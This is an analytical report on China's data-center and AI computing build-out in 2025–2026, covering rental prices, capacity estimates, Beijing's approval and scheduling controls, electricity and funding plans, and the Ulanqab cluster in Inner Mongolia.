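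Shanghai Metals Market, a company that normally reports metal prices, has started a daily index of chip rents. It converts the H100, three other Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910B into equivalent units of computing (SMM 2026). *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (Yicai Global 2026) reports that transaction prices in China are opaque and that sellers quote them on different terms. A common standard should help, but the index began on September 21, 2026, too late to cover the summer. Because it combines all the chips, it could also hide a rising rent for scarce ones and a falling rent for the rest.

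Rents may not keep rising. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of Nvidia servers in the preceding weeks. It covers the global market, and prices in China can differ, but it is a reason not to assume the shortage is permanent.

### How large the market is

Estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of as much as 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. In September 2026 they put the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of the year. They tracked individual buildings and excluded about 50 gigawatts of projects still in the pipeline or only announced. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data and advertises it in the article, so it has an interest in presenting other estimates as poor.

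An official count gives a similar total. CAICT reported 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, which could supply about 27 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. The two figures cover different dates and probably different sets of buildings, but they differ by far less than a factor of 15. Both measure the power the buildings can supply, not the power the servers draw.

Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy and fierce price competition alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this to the industry first building for retail customers, who rent a few racks at a time, while big AI companies want whole buildings. AI servers also need more power. One with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four standard racks, so an old data center may have many empty racks but be unable to host AI servers. Those empty racks would raise the vacancy rate without easing the shortage.

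### Weak demand or the wrong capacity

The Strategist's article, dated May 6, 2026 in its print version, argues that demand fell short of planners' expectations. Part of its evidence is that in November 2025 China began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers with Chinese chips. But those chips use more electricity for the same work, and the article says the subsidy was meant to offset that cost. A government could offer it to make Chinese chips competitive even if demand for computing were strong.

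The claim that demand is weak fits 2024 and early 2025 better. Since then, rationing by AI companies and rising use despite higher prices have made it hard to defend for computing as a whole, though it still holds for some older chips and badly run centers. At the other extreme, Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told the November conference that demand was growing three times faster than supply. Tencent sells computing, so Xie has a reason to stress the shortage, and growth in total demand wouldn't by itself fill a center that has the wrong chips.

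Idle centers might still be useful later. Sixth Tone compares them with the optical fiber that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of that fiber sat unused, and Google, Facebook and Netflix later used the cheap capacity to grow quickly. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, told MIT Technology Review that Beijing might regard underused centers as a "necessary evil" in building long-term capability.

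The comparison with fiber works better for the buildings than for the chips. Fiber can last for decades, and new equipment at each end lets an old cable carry more data. Similarly, a grid connection and a cooling system can serve several generations of chips if they can handle the heavier load. AI chips lose value faster because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, though some older chips have kept their value. The H100 came out in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in 2026. But Liang found lower- and mid-tier capacity still underused after demand had been growing for more than a year, so cheap computing alone hasn't been enough to attract users.

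## How Beijing has tried to regain control

In early 2025, three years into the building boom, the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers. Reuters reported this in July in an article carried by Malay Mail, citing two unnamed sources and a document. The NDRC had begun to look more closely at new projects planned after March 20 and had banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter said the agency would also filter out weak projects by requiring, for example, an agreement to buy the computing power and a minimum utilization rate. The person didn't give the thresholds, and the article doesn't define a small project.

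A purchase agreement makes a developer find a customer before building, but an agreement with the government or a state-owned company might satisfy the NDRC without showing any market demand. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build because they expected these customers to buy. The utilization condition is hard to apply to a new center, which has no record of use, so the NDRC would have to rely on a forecast or on how full nearby centers are.

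The ban on small projects applies to local governments, not private companies, so a company could still build a small center. Whether a county could give the company cheap land would depend on whether the NDRC counts that as taking part in the project.

The assessment probably didn't cause most of the more than 100 cancellations that Reuters found. They occurred over the 18 months to July 2025, and only the last four came after March 20. Reuters linked the cancellations to local governments' own worries about returns. By late July 2025, the state had invested 12.4 billion yuan in computing centers that year, about half the total for all of 2024, so spending had slowed little. Most of the money went to Xinjiang, which has no hub.

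Construction also continued over the following year. China had 15.56 million standard racks in use by June 2026, according to CCTV News' *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). That is 43 percent more than CAICT's figure for June 2025. The total gives no sign of a general slowdown, though many of the new racks may belong to projects planned before the cutoff, and the NDRC wanted to remove bad projects rather than stop all building.

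### Xi's rebuke and the approval rules

Xi Jinping criticized the rush at a meeting on urban development in July 2025, complaining that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the remarks on its front page.

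The rebuke set no limit on building, but local officials had reason to take notice because they depend on the party for promotion. Officials who wanted to build could later cite two signs of encouragement from national leaders. In April 2026 the party's Politburo made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. The next month Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to press for faster progress, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

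The July 2024 action plan in principle bars new large data centers from cities whose existing ones are less than half full. The rule binds cities and doesn't cover small centers, a gap that the 2025 ban partly closed. Energy and industry departments at each level of government must punish illegal construction, so city officials may have to act against a project their own leaders want. The plan doesn't provide for a public list of cities below the 50 percent threshold, which makes the rule's effect hard for outsiders to check.

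Large data-center projects now need national approval before construction can begin, according to BloombergNEF, an energy research firm cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. This requirement binds developers directly and could stop a project that a province had approved. The article doesn't give the size threshold or the number of projects Beijing has refused.

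Small and medium projects may still have been a problem in 2026. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumors that the NDRC, MIIT and other regulators had circulated guidance on the types of data centers local governments could build. If the rumors are true, the 2025 ban had not been enough. Dongguan announced its 100 billion yuan park in Shatian the same month, though the announcement doesn't mean Beijing has approved it.

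### Listing, scheduling and selling capacity

To fill data centers that already exist, which the approval rules can't do, the government is building the national integrated computing power network. It would let customers in one place use spare capacity in another. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, told Xinhua that using computing should become as convenient as using electricity.

An operator would connect its center to a national platform, report its free capacity and list it for sale. A customer would specify how much computing and network capacity it needed, and the platform would choose a suitable center, send the work there and return the results. For instance, a laboratory in Shanghai that needed 500 chips for a weekend might get them from a half-empty center in Gansu. The platform could also run less urgent work at quieter times of day.

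MIIT has been developing the system with the three state telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, according to the Reuters report. The companies are obvious partners because they own long-distance fiber and many data centers. Owning data centers also means they would help run a market in which they compete with other sellers. Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer of CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. Chen's slides repeated the national target of linking public computing capacity by 2028. That target covers only public capacity, so a company like ByteDance would not have to offer the capacity it rents for its own use.

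In September 2026, MIIT announced that China had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Monitoring lets officials see where capacity is and how much is in use. It could make the 50 percent rule easier to enforce, since Beijing would rely less on figures from local governments, but it doesn't move work to idle centers.

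It is unclear how complete the monitoring is. Xinhua reported in July that a national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected about 70 percent of China's AI computing. MIIT's announcement was about the "China Computing Power Platform", which may or may not be the same system. The platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 registered business users and 2,000 listed products, according to Economic Information Daily, a Xinhua newspaper. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported just over 200 service providers. By comparison, Chen said in 2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers. These figures do not show how much computing customers have bought through the marketplace.

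Scheduling is technically harder than monitoring. NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said at a June 2026 briefing that the technology and mechanisms for both still needed a breakthrough, Science and Technology Daily reported. One obstacle is the mixture of incompatible chips. Chen said users would "not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer". This assumes that someone else has already adapted the users' software.

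The long-distance network is in better shape. By the end of 2025, China had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and the delay from every province to all eight hubs was under 20 milliseconds, according to Li.

Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that scheduling work across centers had raised utilization on the national supercomputing network from below 50 percent to full load. Sugon has an interest in the project, and Xinhua doesn't say how utilization was measured or over what period, so the network may have reached full load only at busy times.

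### Electricity and the 2026–2030 plans

Beijing wants the build-out to continue under its direction. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the government promises to take East Data, West Computing further and build the integrated network, People's Daily reported. The plan also calls for "orderly" construction. MIIT's plan for the period, published in September 2026, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, about four and a half times the 2,185 EFLOPS of June 2026. The ministry also wants automated monitoring, higher utilization and a single national market for computing services, according to CCTV News.

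The accompanying energy plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand, while the previous one classed data centers as new infrastructure to build efficiently (Ma, 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*). Wind and solar farms in the west often produce more power than the grid can take. Ma argues that Beijing wants data centers to absorb the surplus, which gives it a second reason to send them west.

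A separate renewable energy plan, released in July 2026, requires developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This could be a strong control, because a data center can't run without power. Developers can comply by connecting a data center directly to a wind or solar farm, but by the end of September 2026, local authorities had approved only 12 such connections for computing, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). Li also acknowledged that problems in planning and pricing between the computing network and the grid remain unresolved.

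Planners don't have a firm forecast of electricity demand either. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, about 6 percent of China's electricity. BNEF forecasts 329 billion for data centers, or 2.4 percent. The two may define the sector differently, but a gap that large could affect how many power lines and wind farms China builds to supply it.

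Governments can also use electricity prices to influence which chips companies buy. The discounts The Strategist reported for data centers with Chinese chips, up to half the power bill, could have a large effect. China Mobile's AI center in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, more than 70 percent of its operating expenses, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Halving that bill would cut operating expenses by more than a third. Those expenses probably exclude the cost of the chips, so the effect on total cost would be smaller.

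Such discounts can work against the other controls. In the July 2024 plan, the NDRC told regions to end the preferential power prices they had introduced for energy-intensive industries. Yet Zhang and Xu report that in June 2026 Jiujiang, outside the hubs, was seeking lower power prices for its computing industry. If the central government lets some places offer discounts to promote Chinese chips, it will find it harder to refuse others.

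### Who pays

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The NDRC would lead the project, which would connect scattered centers by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of its core technology, including chips. The requirement to use Chinese suppliers could slow construction. In August, an executive at a power engineering group said new orders for Chinese chips might take a year to fill, Yicai reported.

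The following month, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, saying computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang said the money would come mainly from enterprises and leave a great deal of room for private investors. In June, Li had said market forces would play a "decisive role", according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

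| Amount | What it covers | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | National network of AI data centers over five years, in a draft plan | State-led, with state telecoms companies as main operators |
| 4 trillion yuan | New direct investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | Mainly enterprises |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | Information infrastructure by the end of 2030, in MIIT's plan | Not stated |
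| At least 300 billion yuan | Financing for computing companies, 2026–2030 | Bank of China and partners |

Neither Constantin nor Xinhua explains how the 2 trillion relates to the 4 trillion. The smaller sum could be the state-led part of the larger one, or the draft may have changed or covered different things, so adding them would be a mistake. MIIT's 3.8 trillion covers information infrastructure in general but is still less than the NDRC's figure for computing alone, so the two agencies must be counting differently.

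"Enterprises" includes state-owned companies such as China Mobile, so Jiang's statement would still hold if half or more of the 4 trillion yuan came from state-owned companies. The state-owned Bank of China plans to support at least 100 major AI computing centers, Economic Information Daily reported. In August the NDRC discussed a permanent arrangement for coordinating projects with the two state grid companies, the three telecoms companies and other computing firms, according to Yicai.

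Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. Ma suggests that one reason may be that Chinese technology companies rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, is in one of the eight hubs, about 350 kilometers from Beijing. By the end of 2025 it had 84 data-center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan in total, according to Caixin Global. Most were for AI computing. The projects appear to match what the planners wanted, which was large centers in a designated region with plenty of wind and solar power.

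Ulanqab's success is weak evidence that Beijing can make companies build where they would rather not, because the companies had their own reasons to go there. Electricity costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the average temperature is 4.3°C, and a signal reaches Beijing in about 4 milliseconds. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project in the city in 2020, two years before the launch of East Data, West Computing. It ran out of capacity there when demand rose sharply in late 2023, around the time other operators were announcing centers they would struggle to fill.

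Data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts and 85 percent more than a year earlier. Idle servers use some power, but much less than busy ones, so electricity use is better evidence than a list of signed projects that a remote center can attract customers.

Satellite images show that VNET, a data-center company, began clearing land for its Ulanqab campus in March 2024 and had the first building operating by July 2025, according to *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 221 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and expects 700 megawatts by late 2027. The estimate is based on visible cooling equipment and assumptions about the chips, which Epoch AI believes are Huawei's, and it doesn't measure how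 much of the site's capacity is in use. ByteDance may be the user, but Epoch AI calls that speculative.

DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt center is at a much earlier stage. The company hopes to have part of it working by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to the data-center directory Baxtel, which cites Bloomberg.

Inner Mongolia plans to put 731.1 billion yuan into computing, but projects already operating account for only 7.46 percent of that, or about 55 billion yuan, according to Trivium China. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that Ulanqab and Hohhot signed another 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan in August. Trivium China asks whether provincial expansion on this scale will conflict with Beijing's warnings against wasteful building.

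The plan equals about 18 percent of the 4 trillion yuan that the NDRC expects nationwide, which isn't obviously out of proportion, since Inner Mongolia already has roughly 17 percent of China's AI computing. A low operating share is normal when most projects are new. The larger risk is that many provinces make similar plans for the same customers. More than 60 percent of Inner Mongolia's capacity serves Beijing, according to Li and Yuan, so the region depends heavily on demand from one city.

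Other western clusters are growing too. Qingyang, in Gansu, now has more than 110,000 standard racks in operation, over three times the number reported in August 2025 but still short of its original plan for 2023. BNEF finds that more than half of the data-center capacity planned or under construction in China is in the north and northwest. It expects these regions to have about a third of the country's operating capacity by 2030.
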